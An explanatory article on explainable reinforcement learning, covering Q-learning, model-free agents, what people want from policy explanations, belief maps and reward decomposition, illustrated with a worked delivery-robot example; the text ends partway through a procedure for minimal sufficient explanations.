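# Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies to Humans: Goals, and Why Model-Free Agents Are Hard to Explain

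## Policies, values and model-free learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that scored well, without being shown which action is correct. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, and to make robots walk.

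Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. A policy can work very well even when the people who depend on it don't know why it gives the actions it does. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to help them understand, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from it. Many of the agents in this research are model-free, which means they learn without an explicit model of how the world responds to their actions.

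### States, actions and rewards

The agent's *state* is the situation it is in, and its *action* is what it does there. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) point out that this usually includes a robot's own motors and sensors.

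The result of an action can be uncertain. *Transition probabilities*, written p(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. They depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A problem in this form is a Markov decision process. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions, usually with rewards, from one run of the agent. In many tasks, a run ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as the end of a game, and then a new run begins.

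A policy, written π, assigns each state either a single action or probabilities over several actions. Sutton and Barto call it the core of the agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. Explaining why an agent acts as it does therefore means explaining its policy.

Only the reward specifies the agent's goal. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to express what they want the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If it were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture many of them but lose the game.

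### Return and value

An agent that grabbed the largest reward on offer at each step would often do badly, since a poor step now can lead to a good position later. So the quantity it tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ is the reward for the one after, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting therefore favours getting rewards sooner. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, which makes the discount seem less arbitrary.

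Since the world is partly random, the same policy can produce different returns from the same state. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return (the average over possible outcomes) when the agent starts in s and follows its policy. The *action value* or *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and then follows its policy.

An agent that has learned only V needs the transition probabilities to work out where each action leads before it can choose one. With Q, it can compare the available actions directly and choose the one with the largest value.

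Write V∗ and Q∗ for the values under the best possible policy. They obey a rule called the Bellman optimality equation. In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings at once, plus the discounted value of the best action in the state that follows, averaged over the states that may follow. In symbols:

Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and V∗(s) is the largest Q∗(s, a) in that state. Q∗ therefore appears on both sides of the equation, which stands for a system of equations, one for each pair of state and action. When the numbers of states and actions are finite and γ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q∗ in every state. Because the Q∗ values already account for future rewards, the agent doesn't need to look ahead when it acts, but the reasons behind the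 values are hard for a person to see.

### A robot at a junction

Suppose a delivery robot carrying a parcel stands at a junction. A short corridor leads straight to the customer but has a bad patch of floor where the robot sometimes falls. A long corridor is safe and takes three steps. The designer set the reward to 10 for a delivery and −20 for a fall, with γ = 0.9. The robot always knows where it is.

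| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Short corridor | Delivered (end) | 0.9 | 10 |
| Junction | Short corridor | Fallen (end) | 0.1 | −20 |
| Junction | Long corridor | First stretch | 1 | 0 |
| First stretch | Go on | Second stretch | 1 | 0 |
| Second stretch | Go on | Delivered (end) | 1 | 10 |

The short corridor gives its reward on the first step, so no discount applies and its value is the expected reward, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. In the long corridor the reward of 10 is certain but comes on the third step, so the discount applies twice and the value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Working backwards with the Bellman equation gives the same figure. The second stretch has a value of 10, the first stretch 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the choice of the long corridor at the junction 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

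The robot takes the long corridor. The margin is small and depends on both the building and the designer's choice of γ. With γ = 0.8, the long corridor would be worth only 6.4, and the robot would take the short one despite the risk.

### Learning the values by trial and error

All of that arithmetic used the probabilities in the table, and a new robot does not have them. It can still learn the values. The best-known method is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that it works under certain conditions. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

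Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The expression in brackets is an error, the difference between a fresh estimate and the old one. The fresh estimate is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The step size η sets how far the old estimate moves towards the fresh one. If the next state ends the run, no further reward follows, so the fresh estimate is just the reward r.

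Let the robot start with every estimate at 0 and use η = 0.5. It tries the short corridor and delivers the parcel:

0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5

On the next trip it takes the short corridor again and falls:

5 + 0.5 × (−20 − 5) = −7.5

The table now holds only the value −7.5 for the short corridor. It doesn't record that there were two trips, that one succeeded, or that the other failed because of a fall.

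It is also a bad estimate of the true value, 7. With a step size of 0.5, the latest event makes up half of the new estimate, so one fall can outweigh a long run of deliveries. The order of events also matters, since a fall and then a delivery would have left the estimate at 0. The robot can correct this by shrinking the step size as it gains experience. If it uses 1 on the first trip, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, its estimate is the plain average of all the results. That average is −5 after these two trips and approaches 7 over many more.

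Shrinking steps are one condition of Watkins and Dayan's proof. (More exactly, the step sizes for each pair must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.) The other is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. For example, after its fall the robot compares −7.5 for the short corridor with the initial 0 for the long one. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will never enter the short corridor again, and the −7.5 will never be updated. The robot happens to make the right choice, but it does so using an estimate that is wrong by 14.5. To avoid getting stuck, agents in training usually take a random action now and then, commonly with a small fixed probability ε (epsilon).

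When the robot uses the long corridor, it needs more trips before the reward for a delivery affects its estimate at the junction. With η back at 0.5, the first trip changes only the estimate for the last step, from 0 to 5. The second trip raises the estimate for the step before it to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The estimate for choosing the long corridor at the junction stays at 0 until the third trip, when it rises to about 1.01. The robot never received a reward at the junction itself. It calculated that estimate from the estimate for the next step, which it had calculated from the estimate for the last step.

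### With and without a world model

The robot never estimated that the short corridor succeeds nine times in ten. Q-learning is model-free because it works without such estimates. Watkins and Dayan describe it as letting agents learn to act well from the consequences of their actions "without requiring them to build maps of the domains".

A *model-based* agent learns, or is given by its designers, a *world model*, which predicts the next state, and usually the reward, from the current state and action. It plans by using this model to predict the results of possible actions before taking them. A model-based robot that had gone down the short corridor 100 times and fallen 10 times would estimate the risk of a fall at 0.1 and calculate the value of 7 itself. Someone who asked about its choice could at least see the forecast it was based on.

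The two kinds of agent also react differently to a change in rewards. Suppose the owner pads the floor and cuts the penalty for a fall from −20 to −5. The short corridor is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, which is more than 8.1. A model-based robot can put the new penalty into its calculation and switch at once. A Q-learning robot doesn't do this calculation, so it must go down the short corridor many more times until new results outweigh the old estimate.

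Model-free learning has drawbacks in ordinary training too. Murphy notes that it can need a very large number of interactions to find a good policy, which is a problem when each one involves a real machine. Its advantage is that the agent can act well without learning how its world works. Sutton and Barto describe a spectrum between model-free and model-based methods, where some systems learn by trial and error while also learning a model from the same experience and planning with it.

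*Policy gradient* methods are also model-free, but unlike Q-learning they adjust the policy directly, and the simplest of them keep no table of values. Suppose the robot takes the long corridor with probability p. Its expected return at the junction is then 8.1p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + 1.1p. This grows with p, so the robot should move p towards 1. The robot has no access to this formula, so it has to estimate the slope from its own trips, each of which returns 8.1, 10 or −20. In the basic version, the robot makes the action it has just taken more likely after a positive return and less likely after a negative one, by an amount that grows with the size of the return.

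Policy gradient estimates are very noisy and learning can be slow, so many systems also train a value function to reduce the noise. These are called actor-critic methods, with the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic. According to Murphy, policy gradients have two advantages over Q-learning. They provably reach at least a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, and they easily handle continuous actions such as a steering angle, where an agent cannot check every option to find the largest Q-value. However, they give anyone trying to explain the agent even less information, because a pure policy gradient agent learns only probabilities for its actions, without values for comparing them.

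### Why a neural network replaces the table

The robot's table has four entries, two at the junction and one for each stretch of the long corridor. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, according to Sutton and Barto, and no computer could store a table with a row for each. A camera image of just ten by ten pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or roughly 10³⁰. A robot that steered by such images would hardly ever see the same one twice, so even in a table of unlimited size, most of the rows it needed would be blank.

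Deep reinforcement learning puts a neural network in place of the table. The network takes the state as input and computes an estimate Q(s, a; w) for each action, where w stands for its adjustable parameters, or weights. Training changes w so as to shrink the square of the same error that drives tabular Q-learning:

[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; w) − Q(s, a; w)]²

The best-known early system of this kind is the deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015, which learned to play Atari video games from screen images and beat human players at several of them. Other systems use a network for the policy itself, which takes the state as input and outputs probabilities over actions. Actor-critic systems train both a policy network and a value network.

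In a table, a fall in the short corridor changes one entry, but in a network it changes weights that every estimate shares, so the values of other states change too, including states the agent has never visited. This is how the network can give a usable answer for an unfamiliar image, but it is also why training can go wrong. Watkins and Dayan's proof assumes a table, and Murphy describes how Q-learning with a network can become unstable because the training target is computed with the same weights that each update changes.

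During training, DQN stores transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and samples them at random, so it can learn from each one several times. A developer who saved the buffer could look up the robot's falls. But the finished policy does not use the buffer to choose actions, and the buffer does not show how much each transition changed the weights.

The trained agent picks its actions by passing the state through what may be millions of unlabelled weights. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, called explainability in the model-free case "scarcely explored". They wrote that it is difficult because people cannot understand the networks and because it is impossible to cover every combination of state and action.

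## What people want from an explanation of a policy

Explaining a policy means giving someone information that helps them understand why the agent behaves as it does. What counts as an explanation depends on what that person already knows. Krajna and colleagues discuss a definition of an explanation as a fact that the person is not yet sure of and that, if true, would be a cause of what they are asking about. If the delivery robot's owner asks why it took the long corridor, "the short one has a bad patch of floor" is an explanation. A technician who has already measured that patch learns nothing from this answer and might want to hear about the penalty the designer set for a fall.

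### Purposes and audiences

Krajna and colleagues list four purposes for explanations: justifying a decision to those it affects, monitoring a system and finding its faults, improving it, and learning from it when it is better at a task than people are. For the robot, a customer whose parcel came late might want a justification, while a developer would look for faults such as the estimate of −7.5 caused by a single fall. Staff might also learn from the robot if it began to avoid a corridor that nobody had thought dangerous. Learning from a program is harder when the skill is complicated. In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, a report on a 2024 seminar, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2025) note that programs can beat people at Go and ask, "can they teach us how to play?"

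People in different roles need different things from an explanation. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), the engineering standard IEEE P7001 distinguishes end users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that developers often need details they can act on, while end users may do better with a short narrative. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), developers' goals are to spot abnormal behaviour and find an agent's limits, and end users' goal is to know when the agent will work and when it won't. These roles are not fixed, though, and the *Scoresheet* cites interviews in which people took up the viewpoints of roles other than their own.

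The table shows how such people might question the delivery robot.

| Question | Who might ask | An answer |
|---|---|---|
| What will it do? | User | At the junction, it will always take the long corridor. |
| Why this? | User | The long corridor always leads to a delivery. |
| Why not that? | Developer | Falls cut the value of the short corridor from 10 to 7, and the long one is worth 8.1. |
| What if? | Developer | If the risk of a fall were below about 6%, a retrained robot would take the short corridor. |
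| When will it fail? | Inspector | Nobody knows what it will do if a closed door blocks the long corridor, because that never happened in training. |

The 6% comes from the same arithmetic as before. If p is the chance of a fall, the short corridor is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p, which exceeds 8.1 when p is below 0.063.

The trained robot could provide very little of this. Its two values for the junction determine what it will do, and the rest comes from people who know the building and how the robot was trained.

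### Why this rather than that

People who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind, even if they don't mention it. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in philosophy and psychology on these contrastive questions, which have the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil. A good answer cites a cause present in the history of P and absent from that of Q.

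The choice of foil can change the answer. If someone asks why the robot took the long corridor rather than the short one, the answer is the risk of a fall. Now suppose a second robot in the same building, trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.8 instead of 0.9, takes the short corridor. If someone asks why the first robot took the long corridor when the second did not, the answer is the difference in discount factor, because both robots face the risk of a fall.

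Some evidence suggests that people working with agents want this kind of answer. In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), users diagnosed and repaired the behaviour of a program playing Super Mario Bros. They could ask why it did something or why it didn't do something else, and 69% preferred to ask only "why not?" questions, so that they could compare the result with the action they thought best. These questions led to "what if?" questions, since the largest group, 39%, found it most useful to learn what would have to change in the game for the program to choose their suggestion. *Why? Why not? When?* (2021) introduced a visual tool for non-experts built around the three questions in the paper's title, which it counts among the most common about policies.

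A weakness of contrastive questions, as Krajna and colleagues point out, is that the user must already suspect that some other action would have been better. Someone who doesn't know the short corridor exists will not ask about it.

### Local or global, post hoc or intrinsic, reactive or proactive

A *local* explanation covers one decision, such as the robot's turn on Tuesday's trip. A *global* explanation covers the policy as a whole.

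An *intrinsic* explanation comes from a policy that people can read as it stands, such as a short list of rules. A *post hoc* explanation is produced after training, for a policy that wasn't built to be readable. A common method is to train a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the policy. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024) use "interpretability" only for the intrinsic kind and "explainability" only for the post hoc kind. They argue that in areas such as driving and medicine, people need to be able to inspect a policy before it is deployed. However, being readable is not always enough. Anyone can read the robot's table of four values, but the table doesn't give the reasons.

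Krajna and colleagues also distinguish explanations by time. A *reactive* explanation refers only to the present moment, while a *proactive* one refers to expected consequences. If someone asks why a self-driving car stopped, a reactive answer is that a pedestrian appeared in front of it. A proactive answer is that the car would otherwise have hit and possibly killed the pedestrian. People can infer the proactive answer from the reactive one in a familiar situation like this, but not for a strange move in Go, whose point may become clear only much later. Krajna and colleagues therefore want explanations to be proactive as a rule.

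They also want explanations to take account of people's attitudes to risk. The short corridor's value of 7 is an average that no single trip returns. An owner who can't afford to replace a broken robot may care more about the one trip in ten that ends in a fall.

Both demands are hard to meet for a model-free agent. Krajna and colleagues acknowledge that a proactive explanation needs a way to predict what will happen, but a model-free agent has learned to act without one. Anyone who wants such an explanation must therefore get the predictions from somewhere else and show that they match what the agent learned.

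### What exactly to explain

Saulières sorts methods by whether they try to explain the policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a single action. Rachum and colleagues combine the categories of three earlier surveys into five. Both reviews cover far more works on policies and actions than on anything else.

| Target | A question about the robot | Papers in Rachum and colleagues | Works in Saulières |
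|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | How does it choose its routes in general? | 192 | 176 |
| Single action | Why did it take the long corridor on this trip? | 105 | 90 |
| Sequence or trajectory | Which step decided the outcome of this trip? | 11 | 13 |
| Learning | Why did it stop using the short corridor during training? | 17 | no such category |
| Objective | What is it trying to achieve? | 3 | no such category |

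Saulières suspects that sequences get so little attention because the field modeled its approach on research on classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input. Methods for classifiers explain either one output or the whole model. In reinforcement learning, according to the seminar report by Baier, Keane and colleagues, explanations of isolated actions miss much of what makes a series of decisions complex, while summaries of a whole policy are often too general to help.

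The counts also depend on how each survey classifies methods, and there is no agreed taxonomy. For example, Saulières classifies a decision tree that imitates a neural network as an explanation of the policy, because the tree describes the whole policy and an explanation of any one action follows from it. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey with the same main title, put it under "feature importance", their category for methods that show which parts of the current state affect a single action. Other surveys distinguish local from global explanations, or use a framework from psychology about how people explain behaviour.

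Rachum and colleagues argue that people often want a recurring pattern explained, and that all five targets miss this. They imagine a music service that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in answer to 10% of requests. An explanation needs to address why the service plays this song so often. No single choice of the song needs explaining, since the song itself is fine, and an explanation of the whole policy would be mostly about other songs.

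Their solution is to define a behaviour as a function m that assigns a number to each policy, with a higher number meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For example, a developer worried about falls could list N junctions like the one in the example and average the probability that the robot takes the short corridor:

m(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ π(short corridor | sᵢ)

The developer can calculate this from the policy alone, without sending the robot on any trips, and then ask why m is high. Rachum and colleagues suggest how three existing methods could answer such a question, but have not built a method that does.

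### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a label

A classifier's task ends when it labels a photograph, and a map of the pixels that most influenced the label at least partly explains the result. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that the same technique explains less about an agent's action. It may show which features of the state influenced the action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

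Suppose the robot steers by camera, and a map of the camera image highlights a warning sign at the entrance to the short corridor. An engineer now knows that the sign affected the choice. But the robot gets no reward for entering the long corridor. The reason for taking it is the delivery it leads to three steps later, which the map doesn't show because those later states aren't in the image.

Sometimes the reason for an action lies outside the agent's input, for example in its current goal. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving taxi that takes a longer route than expected. The taxi does this because it is on its way to pick up someone else, so its current goal is different from the one the passenger assumed.

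People also refer to later events when they themselves explain an agent's behaviour. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people to explain agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants first watched an agent play. One group read no explanations, another read explanations that referred to the current state and action, and a third read explanations that referred to causes. Everyone then saw new behaviour, predicted the agent's next action and wrote an explanation in their own words. Each participant did this eight times, giving 240 explanations in total, which the researchers broke into pieces and labelled by the concepts they contained.

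Many of the explanations had the form "A enables B, and B causes C". One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers and attack. Madumal and colleagues used this finding to design a method that includes a predicted later action in its explanations.

They say in the introduction to their paper that the explanations "predominantly" referred to a future action, but their counts give this less support. References to the agent's actions and to features of the game were the most common, and the "temporal" label, which covers future actions, came third. The set-up may also have encouraged people to look ahead, since they had to predict the next action on the same page. The study is good evidence that people often mention what an action makes possible, but weak evidence that they mention this most.

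Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, cite the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations appeal to intent. They criticize most methods of explaining reinforcement learning for showing what in the current situation drives an action, but not what the agent expects it to achieve. Malle's figure is not about machines, but Baier and colleagues expect people to treat an agent that acts over time much as they would treat a person, and to want explanations in terms of its intentions and beliefs.

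It is easy to explain a model-free agent's behavior in terms of goals, but hard to know whether the explanation is true. For example, "The robot means to reach the customer safely" fits everything the robot does. But the robot has learned only a number for the long corridor, and that number does not represent a customer.

### Faithful or easy to follow

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what determines the agent's behaviour, whether or not people find it easy to follow. Milani and colleagues distinguish fidelity from relevance to a particular audience and from cognitive load, the mental effort an explanation requires. They note that the last two are hard to measure.

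"The short corridor is dangerous" is true and easy to follow, but it leaves out the discount factor, which also affects the robot's choice. The full calculation is faithful, but few customers would want to read it. For a robot this simple, two sentences could cover both the risk and the delay, but a short explanation of a policy with millions of weights has to leave almost everything out.

An explanation that omits details is less of a problem than one that is false. Some systems learn to explain an agent's actions by imitating explanations that people wrote. Milani and colleagues warn that the results can be plausible but invalid, in which case any trust they create is unfounded. Krajna and colleagues also consider deliberate deception. For example, a bank that refused a loan because of illegally obtained information could give the customer a different reason that fits everything the customer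 knows, and the customer would see no reason to go to court.

Asking people whether they like an explanation will not catch such cases. Even with honest explanations, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) found no correlation between most of the ratings users gave and how accurately they identified an agent's goal. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that regulators and auditors need a formality that may conflict with the simplicity end users want. One solution is to write separate explanations for the two groups, as long as someone checks both against the policy.

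### From "scarcely explored" to 250 papers

In 2022, Krajna and colleagues called the model-free case "scarcely explored", and their own review table lists 28 works. In the same year, Milani and colleagues found 92 papers that met their criteria for explainable reinforcement learning, so the field was small but not empty. Saulières counted 238 papers directly within the field in a survey from October 2026, which includes papers up to 2024.

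These surveys used different criteria, so we can't calculate a growth rate from their figures. Saulières also doesn't sort works by whether the agent is model-free. Still, so many methods now exist that the phrase from 2022 no longer describes the field well. The field now has too little evidence about which methods work. Only 55 of the 238 papers (23%) compare their explanations with those from another method of explaining reinforcement learning, and the same number report a user study.

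Saulières therefore asks for more comparisons, more user studies and shared measures of quality. A developer who wants to know which parts of the state matter to an agent has many methods available but little basis for choosing among them. One exception is a benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, which tests these methods for fidelity, stability and computing time. Saulières also wants researchers to build proper interfaces for their methods, since a good explanation is of little use to someone who can't work the tool that produces it.

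## What a learned value leaves out

The trained robot stores only two numbers for its choice at the junction, 8.1 for the long corridor and 7 for the short one. If its owner asks why it took the long corridor, the answer "because 8.1 is more than 7" is true but only repeats that the robot ranked that corridor higher.

A second building could have a sound floor, so the robot never falls, but a short corridor that leads to a side door, where a delivery earns 7 instead of 10. The long corridor is the same as before. A fully trained robot in this building has the same two values at the junction as in the first and makes the same choice. The owner should repair the floor only in the first building, but cannot tell from the values alone which building the robot is in.

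Q-learning loses this information because it adds up different kinds of reward, discounts them by when they arrive, averages over what might happen, and keeps only the result. Several methods keep some of the lost information, broken down by outcome, kind of reward or time.

### Two routes worth 2

Yau and colleagues proved a theorem about this problem. They want to know which future an agent "expects", meaning the future states that went into its estimate of an action's value. Their proof uses a small decision problem, with no discounting or randomness, that ends after the agent makes two choices.

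| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | a₀ | s₁ | 0 |
| s₀ | a₁ | s₂ | 0 |
| s₁ | a₀ | End | 2 |
| s₁ | a₁ | End | 1 |
| s₂ | a₀ | End | 1 |
| s₂ | a₁ | End | 2 |

The agent can get 2 by going through either s₁ or s₂, so both actions at the start have a value of 2. Someone who knows only that the start is worth 2 can't tell which route the agent expects to take. The theorem states that this ambiguity makes a post hoc interpretation impossible whenever a decision problem has more than one optimal policy. Yau and colleagues point out that the theorem rules out the shortcut of training a program to predict an agent's behaviour from that of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

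The theorem requires a tie between optimal policies, but the problem also occurs without one. The robot's junction has no tie, and the values there are still consistent with two different buildings.

The theorem is also narrower than Yau and colleagues' conclusion that no post hoc method could produce explanations of this kind, because their proof applies only to someone who sees just the value. Someone who also has the policy and a simulator of the environment can see that the agent picks a₀ at the start, follow that action to s₁, see that the agent picks a₀ again, and report the whole route. Some methods explain actions by this kind of forward simulation.

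A simulation shows what will happen, but not the assumptions behind the agent's estimates. The half-trained robot, for example, delivered one parcel through the short corridor, fell on the next trip and was left with an estimate of −7.5. An accurate simulator would show a 10% risk of falling, but that estimate reflects a different risk. Yau and colleagues list several reasons why learned values and simulations differ, including chance, mismatches between the training environment and the real one, systematic biases in the learning method, and replay buffers.

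### Recording the expected outcomes

Their remedy is to save the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside Q, the agent keeps a *belief map*, written H. For each state and action, H(s, a) is itself a table, which holds the expected number of future visits to every pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates Q, it also updates H:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a∗) − H(s, a)]

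Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, and a∗ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The belief map uses the Q-learning update rule with 1(s, a) in place of the reward the agent has just received.

A belief map is *consistent* with the Q-values if multiplying each expected count by the reward for that pair, and adding up the results, gives the Q-value:

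Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ H(s, a)[x, y] R(x, y) = Q(s, a)

The sum runs over every state x and action y. Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this holds throughout training. Both tables start at zero, so it holds at the beginning. Now suppose it holds before some update. The new H(s, a) is made up of a share 1 − η of the old map and a share η of 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a∗). Multiplying by the rewards turns the old map into Q(s, a), the mark into the reward r, and H(s′, a∗) into Q(s′, a∗). The total is

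(1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [r + γ Q(s′, a∗)]

which is what Q-learning computes as its new value. The equation therefore still holds after the update, even at a stage of training when the values are badly wrong. If H starts with random numbers instead of zeros, the equation can fail at first, though the counts eventually converge to the right ones.

The proof assumes that each pair of state and action has a fixed reward, but in the short corridor the reward depends on chance. Yau and colleagues had the same difficulty with the card game blackjack and solved it by adding extra states for the possible results of a game. For the robot, it is enough to count two outcomes, delivered and fallen, at the step when each pays its reward. After long training, the map for the short corridor is (0.9, 0.1) and the map for the long one is (0.81, 0). Multiplying by the rewards of 10 and −20 gives the familiar values:

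- Short corridor: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- Long corridor: 0.81 × 10 + 0 × (−20) = 8.1

In the second building, the map for the short corridor would contain one certain delivery and no falls, so the owner could now tell the two buildings apart.

The map also explains the estimate of −7.5. With η = 0.5, the first delivery moves the short corridor's map from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0), and the fall then moves it to (0.25, 0.5). The value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −7.5. A developer can see that the estimate gives a fall a weight of 0.5, five times the true risk, and that the robot needs more practice in that corridor.

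A map can pass the consistency check and still be wrong. For the short corridor, a map of (0.7, 0) would also give 7, though it contains no falls. The reason to trust a belief map is that it went through the same updates as the Q-values.

The idea of counting future states predates its use in explaining agents. Peter Dayan introduced the *successor representation* in 1993, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) defines it as the expected discounted number of visits to each state, which gives the Q-value when multiplied by the rewards. Yau and colleagues added a way to keep such counts consistent with a particular agent's values as it learns.

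These counts make it easy to work out what would happen if the rewards changed. If the owner pads the floor, for example, the map gives the short corridor's new value, 8.5, without any new trips. But the counts still describe the old policy. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) splits the values of footballers' actions into expected future features of play, such as the value of shots, and a weight for each. It treats any recalculation with new weights as a sensitivity analysis only, because a team trained on those weights might play differently. This doesn't matter at the junction, because the robot has no more choices to make once it has entered a corridor.

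### Belief maps in practice

Blackjack players try to get close to 21 without going over, which is a "bust" and loses the game. They can "hit" (take another card) or "stick" (stop). Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed replay buffer. They gave both agents a hand worth 7 against a dealer showing 5, and compared each agent's belief map for a hit with a forward simulation of the same move.

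The poorly trained agent's map gave more weight to going bust, so the agent stopped drawing cards too early. A simulation can show that an agent plays cautiously, but the belief map also shows the exaggerated risk that makes it do so.

In another test, a taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The maps for the agent's best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes, so the ambiguity in the theorem does arise in trained agents. The evidence for belief maps as explanations consists of pictures like these. Yau and colleagues checked the consistency equation numerically in each environment, but did not measure how often a map leads a developer to the right diagnosis.

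The guarantee does not extend to deep networks. A neural network starts with random weights, so neither Q nor H starts at zero, and the first step of the proof fails. The second step can also fail, because Yau and colleagues use a separate network for the belief map, and an update to shared weights need not change the two networks' outputs by matching amounts. They found that the maps were still informative, but warn that a deep network's map could misrepresent an agent's intention.

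The size of the belief map is a further obstacle. One test by Yau and colleagues was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with two possible actions and the situations sorted into 162 states. The network for Q has two outputs, while the network for the belief map has 648, one for each combination of an action now with a state and action later. A full map is infeasible for a robot that steers by camera. Yau and colleagues suggest instead counting a few concepts that people understand. A chess program's map could then show that a move will lead to a pinned knight.

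### One value for each kind of reward

A much smaller record is enough if the question is which rewards drive a choice. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into kinds and learn a separate Q-value for each. The values for the separate kinds, or components, add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s, a)

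For the robot, the natural kinds are delivery and falling.

| Kind of reward | Long corridor | Short corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 8.1 | 9 | −0.9 |
| Falling | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Total | 8.1 | 7 | +1.1 |

The last column is a *reward difference explanation*. The robot takes the long corridor to avoid falls, even though the delay reduces its reward by 0.9. In the second building, the falling row would be zero for both corridors, and the whole difference would come from delivery.

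An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, updates each component of the value as if the agent will next take the action that is best for that component's kind of reward alone. That action can differ between components, but the agent can take only one action at a time. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action with the highest total value in the next state, and update every component as if the agent will take that action. They prove that when the values are stored in a table, and under the usual conditions for Q-learning, each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy.

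They showed the difference in a grid world with cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster. An agent trained with the earlier method stopped directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. It did this because taking the treasure would have ended the run, and its gold component gave extra value to every action that kept the run going, as if the agent would later fetch the gold. The treasure component was calculated as if the agent would come back for the treasure. These components were useless for predicting what the agent would do, but they explained its choice, because it acted on their sum.

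Juozapaitis and colleagues also used reward decomposition to study an agent that played the game Lunar Lander well. Designers add small "shaping" rewards for things like low speed to guide the agent while it learns. The researchers found that these rewards almost entirely governed the trained agent's decisions, even close to the landing pad, where they had expected the crash penalty to matter most. Their case studies were for experts, and they left tests with ordinary users to a separate study.

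### The shortest sufficient list of reasons

With ten kinds of reward, a full table of differences is hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which consists of a short list of advantages and a short list of disadvantages. Suppose the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, and let Δ꜀ be the difference Q꜀(s, a₁) − Q꜀(s, a₂) for each kind of reward. The calculation has four steps:

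1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. The total, d, is the disadvantage that a₁ has to overcome.
2. Find the smallest set of positive differences that add up to more than d. This set is MSX⁺.
3. Add up MSX⁺ without its smallest member. The result, v, is an advantage that falls just short.
4. Find the smallest set of negative differences whose sizes add up to more than v. This set is MSX⁻, and it shows why every reason in MSX⁺ is necessary.

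If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest total wins.

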